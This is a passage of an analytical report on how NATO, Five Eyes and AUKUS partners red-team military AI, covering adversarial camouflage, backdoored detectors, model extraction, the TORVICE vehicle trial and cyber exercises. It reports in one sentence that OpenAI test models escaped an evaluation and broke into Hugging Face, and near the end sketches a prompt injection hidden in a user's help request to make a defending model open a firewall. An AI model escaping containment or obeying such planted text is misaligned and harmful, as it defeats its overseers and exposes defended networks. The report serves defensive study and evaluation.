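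Belgian researchers have continued the work on camouflage with a project that runs from 2023 to 2027 and has a budget of €400,000. The Royal Military Academy's project page, *AI-Resistant Camouflage*, shows the results of running a common detector on a photograph from the launch of new Belgian uniforms in April 2022. The detector marked the camouflaged soldiers about as confidently as it marked the defence minister. The academy plans to print patterns and test them outdoors in varying light, which would fill the largest gap in the Norwegian and Dutch experiments, both of which altered only digital pictures. Later tests will involve moving targets and thermal cameras. A 2025 paper from the project examines realistic patches against vision transformers, a newer family of image models, and whether attacks carry over to them.

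The Norwegian and Belgian researchers want to hide their own ships and soldiers from an enemy's AI. A pattern that hides a Belgian soldier from a common detector is also a good test for a Dutch detector built on the same model. But the better the pattern works, the more reason Belgium has to keep it secret, because an enemy who obtained it could train its AI to detect soldiers despite it. Allies may therefore be least willing to share the attacks that would be most useful for testing each other's systems.

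### Hidden faults and the case for common measures

Robust accuracy does not measure whether somebody planted a fault in a model before it was sold. De Marchi, Sharp and colleagues (2021) set out this problem for a multinational STO task group in *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*, which won the best-paper award at a NATO symposium. They ask whether somebody could train a missile detector to ignore one type of missile without the buyer ever finding out, because the model is so large and complex.

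This would barely change the score on an ordinary accuracy test. If 10 of 1,000 test pictures show that missile and the detector misses all 10, its accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. An evasion test, which makes small changes to the pictures, wouldn't reveal the cause either. A tester would need pictures of the right type of missile and would have to sort the results by type. Sorting by type still wouldn't expose a trigger like the yellow cross.

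De Marchi and colleagues argue that researchers put plenty of effort into manipulating learning systems but too little into making them more robust. The task group planned to study how such hidden training works, how to prevent it, and what documentation a customer should demand. It wanted systems to record how they reached a decision, so that an officer could later show why the system recommended an action and whether the recommendation was right given the information available. The Five Eyes agencies rely on suppliers to certify their data, whereas the task group wanted methods that would let customers find out more than suppliers tell them.

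Common measures would help, because two countries can't pool evidence about a supplier's model if they score it differently. *Evaluation of Robustness Metrics for Defense of Machine Learning Systems* (Roli and Ledda, 2023) applies robustness measures to militarily relevant demonstration scenarios to show how they could help detect and handle attacks. Its suggestions for further research include methods for checking whether a system meets a robustness requirement. Such a requirement would have to specify the attack, the limit $\varepsilon$, the access level, the test pictures and the score. The TNO table shows the effect of leaving out just the score.

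If allies fix all of this in advance, a supplier who knows the exact test can train the detector to pass it and still leave it open to a slightly different attack. The test would probably need a fixed part, so that allies can compare results, and a free part in which the red team can attack however it chooses.

### ATLAS and the team built around it

A catalogue of attacks is easier to agree on than a score. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a catalogue called ATLAS, which began around 2020 as a table of threats to machine learning that MITRE drew up with Microsoft and about a dozen other companies. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. Its entries describe attackers' tactics, which are their goals at each stage, and the techniques they use to achieve them. An analyst can describe a real incident as a sequence of these entries.

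DefenseScoop's *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance ‘exploratory teams’* gives an example from Christina Liaghati, who managed the work at MITRE. Two people without state backing defrauded the Shanghai tax authority of $77 million over two and a half years by exploiting the way it used facial recognition. Describing the attack as a chain of steps, rather than just saying that someone fooled the facial recognition, shows defenders where they could have stopped it.

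In March 2023 Liaghati and her colleague Keith Manville began leading an STO exploratory team on threats to AI systems used by coalitions. MITRE led a second team on adopting AI, and more than ten countries and NATO bodies backed both teams. Liaghati's team planned to use ATLAS to show which attacks on industry and governments could also affect examples of NATO's own AI use. According to Trifiletti, the team also hoped to share protected data on threats and vulnerabilities and to develop red-teaming exercises.

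Sharing information about flaws soon became a priority. Liaghati told DefenseScoop that executives at Microsoft and Google couldn't simply phone each other when a red team found a serious flaw that probably affected both companies. The team was working on a protected way for NATO and the companies around ATLAS to share such findings. MITRE had in mind a model from American aviation, where it helps collect safety data from airlines and government, removes the names and shares the lessons with everyone.

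Anonymous reporting would probably not work for weapons. Many airlines fly the same aircraft, so an unnamed report could have come from any of them. If only two armies use a certain detector on a certain drone, a useful description of its weakness identifies the owner, and removing the identifying details may leave too little information to fix the fault. Anonymous reports seem more promising for widely used components, such as a public model that many armies adapt.

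Liaghati hoped that the team would become a research task group, but it is not publicly clear whether it did. STO continued to work on the subject, and in October 2025 it held symposium IST-210 on AI security and assurance for military systems in McLean, Virginia, where MITRE has one of its headquarters. The NATO S&T Journal invited expanded versions of selected papers for a special issue planned for autumn 2026. The issue's guest editors come from the US Naval Research Laboratory, Canada's defence research agency, TNO, Lancaster University and a consulting firm. The editor from the consulting firm, Diane Kotras, had co-led the 2023 team on adopting AI.

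The journal is open to all readers, and authors must get each paper cleared for public release by their own authorities. The rule is sensible, but a paper showing how to blind a detector in service would be the least likely to get clearance. The public literature will therefore lean towards methods, old models, and attacks that already have a defence or don't threaten anything in use.

### Copying a model through many clients

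Researchers from Thales in Germany and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology studied defences against model extraction in *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026). The paper came from another NATO symposium, held in Bath in May 2026.

Many defences look for suspicious patterns in the queries that each client (one account or address) sends. The researchers tested a well-known one, PRADA, which raises an alarm when a client's queries are spaced in a way that normal use would not produce. In this test, PRADA needed at least 50 queries from a client to assess that client. The target was a small model that reads handwritten digits with 98.4 percent accuracy, and the attackers could send up to 2,500 queries.

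| Condition | Precision of alarms | Attack queries caught (recall) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacking client | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients, each judged separately | – | 0% | 0% |
| 400 clients, queries pooled | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| Pooled, with 99% ordinary traffic mixed in | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

With 400 clients, each sent only six or seven queries, too few for the defence to run its test. Pooling all the queries solved that problem and beat the original result. When the attackers then hid their queries in ordinary traffic, the pooled defence caught almost every attack query, but 99 of every 100 alarms were false. Only one query in a hundred was an attack, so a defence that raised an alarm at every query would have scored about the same.

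In the last attack, if only 1 percent of the traffic is hostile, the attackers have to send about 250,000 queries to get 2,500 useful ones through, and the owner of a small military service might well notice that volume. The study measures how often the defence spotted the queries but doesn't report how good the resulting copy was. A model that recognises digits is also much easier to copy than one that detects camouflaged vehicles. The zero in the table is therefore not a forecast for a military network, but the reason for it doesn't depend on digits. A defence that judges each client separately can't detect an attack spread across many clients.

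That reason matters especially for coalitions. When several countries use one model over a shared network, each may watch only its own users, so an enemy with a few stolen accounts in each country would look harmless to all of them. To pool the queries, as in the third row, the countries would have to share what their staff ask the model, which can reveal what a headquarters is interested in.

The defence protects only models that people reach over a network. On a captured drone, nobody counts the queries.

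Schwarzer and colleagues released their test software, CerberusAI, as open source. A single file records the target, attack, defence and all settings, so a laboratory in another country can repeat the experiment exactly or swap in its own model. This is cooperation at level 2 of the scale, and it addresses the difficulty with robust accuracy because anyone who receives the result also receives the conditions that produced it.

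### Has any group attacked a fielded system?

None of the public work described here tested attacks on a real military system. FFI attacked classifiers it had trained on hobbyists' photographs, TNO attacked a 2018 detector trained on a public database, and the German team attacked a model that recognises digits. Roli and Ledda used demonstration scenarios. Liaghati's team came closest because it started from NATO's own uses of AI, but it planned to illustrate them with attacks that others had suffered.

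Researchers have good reasons to test public models. Any laboratory in the alliance can obtain YOLOv3 and the vehicle videos, repeat the Dutch experiment and look for mistakes, whereas only a small circle of people could check an attack on a classified detector. A laboratory can also publish a public model's failure without embarrassing a ministry or helping an enemy.

These results don't measure how a weapon would perform. A system in service may follow an object from frame to frame, compare several sensors or show the picture to an operator, and each of these could defeat an attack that works on single images. Van Lier and colleagues say they don't know how their pattern would fare against the best current detectors or those that use motion, and they expect that a trained operator might notice it. The results could also understate a weapon's vulnerability, since a detector that nobody has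 attacked may have weaknesses that a much-studied public model no longer has.

A ministry can close part of this gap on its own by running a published attack on the detector its troops use. Restricted STO reports may describe such tests, but an ally not on the distribution list would not know.

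## What have Five Eyes defence scientists attacked together?

In September 2023, Australian scientists tried to defeat robotic vehicles that Britain and the United States had brought to a training area in South Australia. The trial, called TORVICE, is the clearest public case of one Five Eyes country attacking another's military AI. It went further than the published NATO experiments, which used public or home-made models. Most of the five countries' other joint work took place in simulation or tested whether their systems could operate together.

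### How TTCP works

The five countries' heads of defence research, known as the Principals, govern TTCP. They meet once a year and must all agree on decisions, according to TTCP's *Policies, Organisation and Procedures in The Technical Cooperation Program* (2009). They oversee groups that each cover a broad field. In 2009 there were eleven, including groups for sensors, electronic warfare and land systems, but none for AI. Each group sets up panels for continuing work and action groups for single problems. The US Department of Defense expects an action group to finish within about two years.

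Sometimes the scientists only exchange reports. More often they divide a task between countries, or bring technology from several countries to one country's test range and share the results. Each country pays its own costs, accepts the risk to its own equipment and promises only its best efforts. Countries that want a firmer commitment sign a separate arrangement for the project, and two can do this without the other three.

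TTCP's rules on sharing information matter to a country whose system is attacked in a trial. Suppose the United States brings a drone to a TTCP trial with Canada and New Zealand, and a Canadian team finds a roof marking that hides lorries from it. If the finding counts as Canada's own work, Canada has to tell the other two countries and, subject to secrecy rules, can decide by itself whether to tell Australia and Britain. If it counts as joint work, all three have to agree before anyone else is told. American officials would presumably want to settle whose work such findings will be before the trial. They could still withhold their own red team's earlier reports, because national disclosure policy overrides TTCP's general preference for sharing.

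The countries normally share information classified up to SECRET, which would cover many test results. Scientists can also work temporarily in an ally's laboratory, and anything they learn there counts as disclosed to their own government. The rules forbid giving them duties that could embarrass either country, which is awkward for red-teamers because their job is to find weaknesses. Lending equipment takes longer than lending people. In 2009, the paperwork for loans involving the United States typically took three to six months. Judging by the rules, software may need the same paperwork, and that would be a long wait for a detector that its owner retrains every week.

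### The AI Strategic Challenge at Jervis Bay

TTCP brought many of these people together in 2023 for its AI Strategic Challenge at Jervis Bay, on the Australian coast. More than 150 defence scientists from all five countries ran experiments and demonstrations there, as the Australian Department of Defence (2024) reported. The challenge had five streams of work, and the department named four subjects:

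- detecting and identifying objects with AI on equipment in the field
- sharing resources across the battlefield
- helping soldiers on foot to understand their surroundings
- adversarial AI

Chris Shanahan, who directed the experiments, said the aim was "to put AI solutions under stress in a representative operational environment". Rain, dust or a weak radio link can put a detector under stress without any enemy involvement. But the adversarial stream suggests that at least one attack took place, and Robert Hunjet, the Australian programme leader for AI, listed "performance under adversarial conditions" among the issues the five nations were examining.

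The official accounts give no details of those attacks. *AI technology rises to the challenge* (2024), from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), has photographs of scientists demonstrating some of the equipment, but doesn't identify a target, an attacker or a result. This makes the challenge hard to place on the five-level scale. It could have been a joint attack on systems that countries brought (level 3), or a demonstration of methods that each country then took home (level 2).

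### Attacks on AI network defenders

TTCP has published much more about simulated attacks. Its CAGE challenges invite researchers anywhere to build blue agents, programs that learn to defend a computer network by trial and error. The agents train in CybORG, an open-source simulator. The first two challenges used a small company network and the third a network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues reported on the fourth in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. The team includes scientists from DSTG, Dstl and the research laboratories of the US Army, Navy and Air Force, as well as a researcher at a New Zealand university.

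In the fourth challenge, which appeared in 2024, five blue agents defend a military network and the attacker starts from a contractor's undefended computers. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes the rules. Each agent sees only its own part of the network, and its alarms are sometimes false and miss some attacks. It can examine a computer, remove malicious programs, set up decoys or restore the machine from a clean copy. Restoring takes five time steps and interrupts the machine's users. The team loses points when users can't work or the attacker disrupts a service, so the best possible score is zero.

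The standard attacker is a script that chooses each move with fixed probabilities. To see how much the scores depended on it, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, made the script more aggressive but kept its tools the same. After scanning a computer, for example, it exploited it 80 percent of the time instead of 50, and it returned more often to machines it already controlled. *Trident* (2026) generated attack strategies automatically. The table shows the mean scores of the two defenders researchers most often use for comparison.

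| Defender | Standard attacker | Rice and colleagues' attacker | *Trident*'s attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 | −850 |

*Trident*'s attacker increased the losses of four defenders by an average of 628 percent, to about seven times their usual size. Any defender would suffer some of this increase, because an attacker that concentrates on damage does more harm with each computer it captures. Even so, a score against the standard script is a poor guide to how a defender would cope with an enemy who chooses other tactics.

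The scoring also had problems. Rice and colleagues found that the same defender's score could differ by as much as 14.9 points between two tests on the same 100 simulated networks, because the defender makes some choices at random. That is more than the 4.65 points that separated the top two entries in the challenge. The simulator also ignores a command to an agent that is still busy with its last one, but deducts a point from the team if the ignored command was to restore a computer. The challenge's published reward tables omit that deduction, and deductions for restoring computers made up 41 percent of the points KEEP lost.

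A flaw in a shared test misleads every country that relies on it. But outsiders found this one because TTCP had made the simulator public, and any ally can now correct for it. In Rice and colleagues' study, the attacker only broke into computers that the AI was guarding, and never tried to poison the AI's training or feed it false alarms.

### The agreement between DARPA, Britain and Canada

Three of the five governments are trying to take this kind of defender beyond simulation. In September 2024, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced its first three-way project with the British and Canadian defence ministries. The partners agreed to research, develop and test AI and cybersecurity technology together, with Dstl leading for Britain and Defence Research and Development Canada for Canada. DARPA (2024) says one of their interests is AI that remains trustworthy when skilled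 and well-funded adversaries attack it.

Their most concrete project is CASTLE, which trains AI to defend networks against persistent intruders. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) explains that DARPA hired some contractors to build the simulated networks and others to build the defending agents. The second group must also show that its agents work on part of a real network. This last step matters most because learned agents often fail when their surroundings change even slightly, and many researchers test them only in their training environment.

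It isn't publicly clear what the agreement has produced. CASTLE was already running when the three governments announced the agreement, so the agreement didn't create it. The announcement promised test beds for defensive AI and work on defences that the three countries could use together, but gave no date for either. A useful next result would be a CASTLE agent's score on a real network against attacks that a British or Canadian team chose.

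### TORVICE, the clearest case

TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment) began in 2015, years before AUKUS, as a project between the US Army and Australian defence scientists. *Using long-distance control, Army tests robotic vehicle along challenging Australian terrain* (Aliotta, 2016) describes an early trial at Woomera, where engineers in Michigan controlled a modified Jeep by satellite. Signals took about a second to arrive, and even delays of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds make remote driving much harder, so the Jeep had to do some of the driving itself. Its sensors were good at detecting rocks and trees but had trouble detecting ditches.

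The engineers at Woomera wanted to know how the Jeep behaved normally, so they did not attack it. The Australians recorded its signals to prepare for later attacks. DSTG's *An exciting new take on back seat driving* (2016) sets out a plan to try to defeat the vehicle with electronic warfare in 2017, use the results to strengthen it, and test in 2019 whether the changes had worked. This is a sound design because the team would need a baseline to judge the effects of an attack and a second attack to judge the repairs. It is not publicly clear whether the 2017 and 2019 trials took place as planned.

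The 2023 trial, now under AUKUS, ran from 4 September to 5 October at the Cultana Training Area. Britain supplied two Viking six-wheeled robotic vehicles, according to a Dstl spokesperson cited in Savage's *AUKUS partners trial autonomous systems in Australia*. The United States supplied a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with an autonomy system that the US Army developed. None of the vehicles carried weapons. Some stood in for self-driving missile launchers and others for uncrewed ground vehicles, and they simulated long-range strikes and related missions, including route reconnaissance.

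Australian scientists then attacked the vehicles in three ways, according to US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024). They used electronic warfare, which can jam a radio link, and electro-optical attacks, which the Australian Department of Defence (2024) identified as lasers. They also attacked the systems the vehicles used to work out position and time, such as GPS. The department said the trial measured whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to the network.

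The published accounts describe the trial in much more detail than its findings. The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* mentions "a large number of missions" and says the outcomes are expected to make the systems more resilient. The three governments' announcements do not state how many missions failed, which attack worked best or whether anyone repaired a weakness and retested it. Breaking Defense's *AUKUS nations take aim at robotic ground vehicles* (2024) noted that an American statement didn't even describe the vehicles in detail.

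Most of these attacks struck the vehicles' sensors and links, so how far they tested the learned parts of the software depends on how the software responded. If a false satellite signal shifts a vehicle's estimated position one kilometre east, and the software plans a perfect route from there, the software has made no mistake of its own. Dazzling a camera with a laser comes closer to testing the model, because any detector would then receive a bad picture. But the laser works by depriving the detector of its input, while a printed patch leaves the picture clear and makes the detector misread it. The official accounts don't mention patches, poisoned training data or attempts to copy a model, or disclose whether the Australians knew how the software worked.

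Even if no one attacked the model directly, the trial could still test how the autonomy system responded to an attack, which laboratory attacks on single pictures leave out. Paul Rogers, who directed the US Army's vehicle research centre in 2016, hoped that the robot would sense a problem and adjust its mission. If a vehicle's reported position suddenly jumps, it might compare GPS with its wheel sensors, slow down and signal for help. If its radio link fails, it might carry on, turn back or stop.

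TORVICE reached level 3 on the five-level scale. Britain and the United States chose which vehicles to bring. All of them were stand-ins or experimental platforms, so Australia did not attack a missile launcher that either army was using.

### The other AUKUS trials

TORVICE was one of a series of trials, and the others had a different purpose. The table lists the trials that the three governments have described, including several at sea.

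| Trial | What the partners did | Was there an opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| Upavon, UK, April 2023 | A joint drone swarm found and tracked military targets | None in the published descriptions |
| TORVICE, Australia, September–October 2023 | Robotic vehicles carried out missions under attack | Yes, Australian scientists |
| Project Convergence, US, February–March 2024 | Drones found targets for simulated strikes | None described; the aim was interoperability |
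| Autonomous Warrior, October 2024 | Partners controlled each other's uncrewed systems from across the Pacific | None described; the aim was interoperability |
| Talisman Sabre, Australia, July 2025 | Air, land and sea systems detected and delayed a landing force | A landing force, but no described attack on the AI |
| Maritime Big Play, Australia, late 2025 | More than 200 people tested about 30 new capabilities | None described |
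| Army Warfighting Experiment, UK, March 2026 | Three nations' drone swarms shared data and AI models | None described; the aim was interoperability |
| Rim of the Pacific, Hawaii, July 2026 | Undersea vehicles practised protecting infrastructure | None described |

In the first trial, the three AUKUS countries put jointly developed AI on one another's drones for the first time, Naval Technology reported. They also retrained models while the drones were in flight and exchanged the models with one another, according to AuManufacturing's *Defence AI autonomous system trial the first under AUKUS*.

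The partners repeated this on a larger scale in early 2024 (February and March, according to Janes). The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes drones from each nation sharing airspace while a joint team retrained their AI. Hunjet said the trial let the partners "stretch the technology and test its true capability" (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). That could mean difficult conditions, large numbers of drones or an active opponent, but the department doesn't specify which.

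At Talisman Sabre in 2025, the systems had to find a landing force playing the enemy, according to the Australian Department of Defence's list of trials. The list doesn't record whether the force hid, scattered or used decoys, all of which would challenge a detector. In the same exercise, an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft used AI for the first time, analysing sound from floating sensors to find submarines. The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) describes the AI as helping the crew in real time. A red team could have tried playing misleading sounds into the water, but the published accounts don't mention any such attack.

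More is public about the March 2026 experiment on Salisbury Plain. The partners flew up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises, and improved the AI's ability to spot targets among trees by repeatedly confirming what it had found. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) mentions near-constant rain and a final series of assessed missions that tested the operators and the technology's limits. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) says that enemies in Ukraine are skilled at jamming drones, and presents AI-powered swarms as a way round the jamming. Neither account reports that anyone tested this by jamming the drones in the experiment.

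This matters more as the partners get better at sharing. Australian scientist Hing-Wah Kwok praised their ability to retrain models in the field and "rapidly interchange" them. Each retraining puts earlier red-team results out of date, so the three forces could soon be flying a detector that nobody has attacked in its current form. They also pool training images, which exposes all three to the same poisoning. Running a short set of standard attacks automatically after each retraining would catch some of these problems, but not a hidden trigger that the attacks didn't include.

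The partners may be building a place to do that. The Royal Navy (2026) listed among its aims for the year an AUKUS "test and reference environment" where the three nations could simulate real operations. The partners could easily repeat attacks there, if they decide to include them.

### How rigorous was the red-teaming?

American officials have claimed more than the published evidence supports. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, said in the TORVICE announcement that the partners had "performed rigorous red teaming" to find and reduce weaknesses. It isn't certain which trial she meant, because she referred to "this exercise" just after mentioning the April trial in England. TORVICE's three attack methods give her claim some support if she meant that trial, but the published descriptions of the April trial don't mention an attack.

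There are decent reasons to believe her about TORVICE. The attackers came from a country that had supplied none of the vehicles, so they had less reason to go easy on them. They had a month, a large training area and experience going back to 2015 with a similar vehicle. The vehicles also had missions to complete, which is a better test than checking whether a jammer can block a radio on a bench.

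Readers can't judge how well the vehicles did, because "a large number of missions" doesn't tell them the exact number, the strength of the attack or the results before and after any repair. Suppose a vehicle completed 18 of 20 missions without interference and 9 of 20 under jamming. The drop would be serious, but with 20 missions the true success rate under jamming could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. If engineers then changed the antenna and the vehicle completed 12 of 20, the improvement might be luck.

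Governments have an obvious reason to withhold failure rates, but they would not reveal a weakness if they published the number of missions and whether a second round of attacks followed the repairs. The partners may have shared full results with each other, but outsiders cannot verify that the work was "rigorous".

In a March 2025 presentation, about a year and a half after TORVICE, DARPA (2025) told potential bidders for its SABER programme that the Pentagon had no adequate tools for testing AI under operational conditions, no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams and no range where they could combine physical, digital and cyber attacks. DARPA was making the case for a new programme, so it had an incentive to stress the gaps. Its assessment is still compatible with a good trial at Cultana, because the Australians could have tested the vehicles thoroughly against jamming, lasers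 and false positions even if neither they nor their allies yet had an established way to combine those attacks with one on the model itself.

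## Are AI systems attacked in NATO's cyber defence exercises?

Allies can attack a simulated computer network together far more easily than a vehicle, because the organisers can give each team its own copy and rebuild it afterwards. NATO countries and their partners do this in three regular exercises, called Locked Shields, Crossed Swords and Cyber Coalition. Teams have tried AI in all three, for defence and lately also for attack. But no public account from 2025 or 2026 describes a red team ordered to attack an AI system.

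### How Locked Shields works

CCDCOE, the cyber defence centre in Tallinn, has run Locked Shields every year since 2010. In the scenario, a country called Crimsonia attacks Berylia, a fictional ally, and each blue team plays a rapid-reaction unit sent to help. Berylia's networks run on a cyber range, a closed set of computers for exercises, many of which are virtual machines (programs that behave like separate computers). The exercise is "live-fire", meaning that the red team breaks into the machines, whereas in a tabletop exercise someone would only describe the break-in.

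Each blue team defends more than 140 physical and virtual machines, including office computers, industrial controllers and 5G equipment, according to Dijk, Melella and colleagues (2025) in *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation*. Before the attacks start, the team fixes the vulnerabilities it can find, including backdoors planted by the red team. It then watches for attacks and tries to stop them, reports what it saw, and restores damaged systems from backups. In 2026 the teams had from 13 to 21 April to learn their networks, and the attacks came on 22 and 23 April, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

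Teams earn points for withstanding attacks, reporting incidents and keeping services available. *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats*, Tammsoo's (2026) thesis on the 2024 exercise, also lists a score given by a team that plays the network's ordinary users. The red team automates some of its attacks, and the organisers use event logs to check whether each one succeeded. Scoring availability discourages teams from defending themselves by switching everything off. A team that disconnected the power grid's controllers would stop any attack on them over the network but lose points for the blackout.

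The published figures for the exercise differ slightly, partly because some are from other events. In late March, before the 2026 teams started preparing, CCDCOE held a rehearsal called the Partners' Run, with teams from universities, companies and defence organisations.

| | Locked Shields 2025 | Partners' Run, March 2026 | Locked Shields, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 4,000 | – | About 4,000 |
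| Nations | 41 | – | 41 |
| Blue teams | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Attacks | Over 8,000 | About 6,000 | About 8,000 |

CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) puts the April 2026 exercise at more than 4,000 people. *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026), from NATO's communications agency, NCIA, puts it at nearly 4,000, a negligible difference. NCIA dates the exercise from 21 to 23 April, which probably includes a day before the attacks began.

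If the 8,000 attacks are the total for all teams, each team faced about 500. The teams presumably faced many of the same attacks, since otherwise the organisers couldn't fairly compare scores. SecurityWeek's *From 60 to 4,000* (2025) also reports that the 2025 teams protected more than 8,000 systems. Seventeen teams with 140 machines each would have had only about 2,400, so either the larger figure counts something else too or the networks had grown.

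### AI as a tool for defenders

CCDCOE's stated aim is to build a blue team without people. Dan Ungureanu, the exercise director, told SecurityWeek in 2025 that its research was coming "one step closer to a fully automated Blue Team".

The design, as Dijk and colleagues describe it, dates from 2021, before language models were widely used. Sensors collect network traffic, event logs and users' requests for help, and store them in a database. An AI engine searches the database for signs of an attack and adds what it finds. A separate part, the control logic, decides how to respond. Actuators then carry out the decision, for example by changing a firewall rule or restarting a machine. Language models fit mainly into the AI engine. Dijk and colleagues want to use them first for turning users' requests into commands, writing reports, correcting bad settings, and combining evidence from several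 sources.

They also list what could go wrong. Language models produce false information, and a fully automated team has no human to notice it. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so another program has to select the relevant logs. Because Locked Shields happens once a year, a team that changes its AI has to wait a long time to find out whether the change helped.

Researchers get a second chance each year at the Partners' Run. A joint AI research team from CCDCOE, the Swiss defence procurement agency and the Netherlands Defence Academy has used it for trials. Mauno Pihelgas, a member of the team, describes agents that sort alerts, add context and pick out the incidents most likely to interrupt a service. In one experiment, several machines had the same vulnerability and each agent found it separately, some later than others. If the first agent had shared its finding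 with the rest, the team would have found the problem across the network much sooner.

Pihelgas wrote this for the website of Dynatrace, a software company, and gives no scores for the agents. It is good evidence that the trials happened but poor evidence of how well the agents defended. The same goes for Alias Robotics' *Military-Grade Sovereign AI*, in which the company advertises its performance at Locked Shields 2026. The Swiss-led project was more modest, describing its tools to the Swiss Cyber Storm conference as "early-stage prototypes".

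Tammsoo compared interviews with members of four blue teams against the official 2024 scores and found that successful teams used automation effectively. Automation here includes ordinary scripts. A well-prepared team is likely to have both good scripts and good people, so the comparison can't show how many points the automation earned.

### AI as a tool for attackers

After the 2026 exercise, a CCDCOE representative told Janes that the most novel lesson was about language models with few restrictions. The representative called them a "massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders, one that had not existed in its current form even a year earlier (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*). The quoted remarks don't cover how many of the 8,000 attacks used a language model, or whether those attacks succeeded more often than the rest.

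CCDCOE trains attackers at Crossed Swords. *UGVs join Crossed Swords cyber exercise* (Cowan, 2019) described it as preparation for the specialists who make up the red team at Locked Shields. That year's exercise also included uncrewed ground vehicles, although armies now test AI on real vehicles mostly in separate field experiments. Crossed Swords has since grown into a rehearsal for whole cyber headquarters, which plan attacks and defences alongside special forces and lawyers.

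In 2025 the exercise had about 240 participants and included its first experiment with language models, which its directors presented in Dall and Hladky (2025), *Exercise Crossed Swords*. The organisers ran openly available models on their own small server and gave them the scenario and NATO's planning doctrine to search. Staff planned their operations first without AI and then with it. The models produced results in seconds that would have taken hours to compile, but it took an expert to tell whether they were correct and what was missing.

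The benefit is hard to judge because the staff had already worked on the plan once before they were allowed to use the models, and would probably have been faster the second time anyway. Half of the staff could have started with AI to correct for this. This is a minor criticism, since the directors called the experiment an initial one.

The 2026 exercise went much further. More than 250 people from over 40 countries took part from 2 to 6 November, according to Teige's *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (2026). Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) reports that they used Daybreak, an OpenAI programme that gives vetted organisations access to its cybersecurity models, and built, deployed and evaluated their own agents for cyber operations. The organisers stressed human oversight, which was sensible because OpenAI's test models had escaped from an evaluation and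 broken into Hugging Face four months earlier.

Press coverage cited two figures, but neither measures how the agents performed. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in a month, in work that NCIA runs for NATO's core institutions. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that 95 percent of AI-flagged software flaws turned out to be genuine. Fox and Lion traces that figure to a review of 27 software projects by two EU bodies, in which the software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws. The reviewers examined source code, not live systems, and the review was unrelated to Crossed Swords.

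Evaluating an agent could well include trying to fool it, for example by leaving a file on a target machine with instructions for any agent that reads it. The public accounts of Crossed Swords don't mention such a test.

### AI as a target

The closest public example of an AI target is in Dijk and colleagues' diagram of the simulated network from the 2024 Partners' Run. Their description of the diagram lists "AI surveillance" among the technologies, with 5G, air defence and border security. They don't explain what the surveillance system did or whether the red team attacked it.

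Even if the red team did break into the AI system, that would not necessarily have tested the AI. Suppose the system counted lorries on a border road. An attacker could steal a password and switch it off, but that would be an ordinary cyberattack, and it would work just as well against a simple motion sensor. To attack the model itself, the attacker could feed it pictures of lorries with roofs patterned so that it counted none. That requires someone who can make such patterns, and the papers on cyber red teams in the review that Sinha and colleagues cite describe no attacks of that kind.

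The targets in the April 2026 exercise included air defence and battle management systems. Real ones may contain AI, but the published descriptions don't indicate that the simulated ones did. CCDCOE also wrote that its partners had helped to integrate AI "across key components of the exercise", which is too vague to show whether AI was a target. The year before, for example, CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) listed "AI-driven narratives" among the new features, and these seem to be part of the exercise's story rather than the network under attack.

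The AI that blue teams bring is a more promising target. Dijk and colleagues warn that an attacker might manipulate a defending language model into issuing malicious commands. Locked Shields offers an obvious way to try this, because blue teams must answer simulated users' requests for help. A red team that took over a user's account could ask for the firewall to be opened for urgent maintenance, and include a hidden line for the model with a claim that the security chief had already approved the request. If the model could change firewall rules by itself, the attackers would get in without exploiting a software flaw. They could also try to log in with an instruction as the user name. The login would fail, but the system would record the instruction in a log that the model reads.

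The 2021 design offers some protection because the control logic sits between the AI engine and the actuators. A fixed rule there could keep the firewall closed even if the model recommended opening it. Such rules also reduce the speed that makes automation attractive, so teams will be tempted to loosen them under pressure. A live exercise would be a good way to find out how much teams loosen them.

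The scoring may be one reason why organisers haven't made a point of attacking AI systems. Teams in a competition need to face the same attacks, and the red team can't attack the AI of a team that didn't bring any. The organisers could solve this by giving every team the same public model to protect. The red team could then attack all sixteen copies in the same way, and no country would have to reveal anything about its own AI.

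### Cyber Coalition and an exercise in Bydgoszcz

Cyber Coalition is NATO's own exercise. The alliance's Military Committee governs it and Allied Command Transformation leads it, according to Fiorenza's *NATO practises collective cyber defence during Cyber Coalition 2025*. Countries use it to practise working together when an attack affects several of them. More than 1,300 people took part in 2025, most of them remotely. They came from 36 NATO and partner nations and worked through seven scenarios, according to The Watch's *Amid rising threats, NATO holds its largest-ever cyber defense exercise* (2026).

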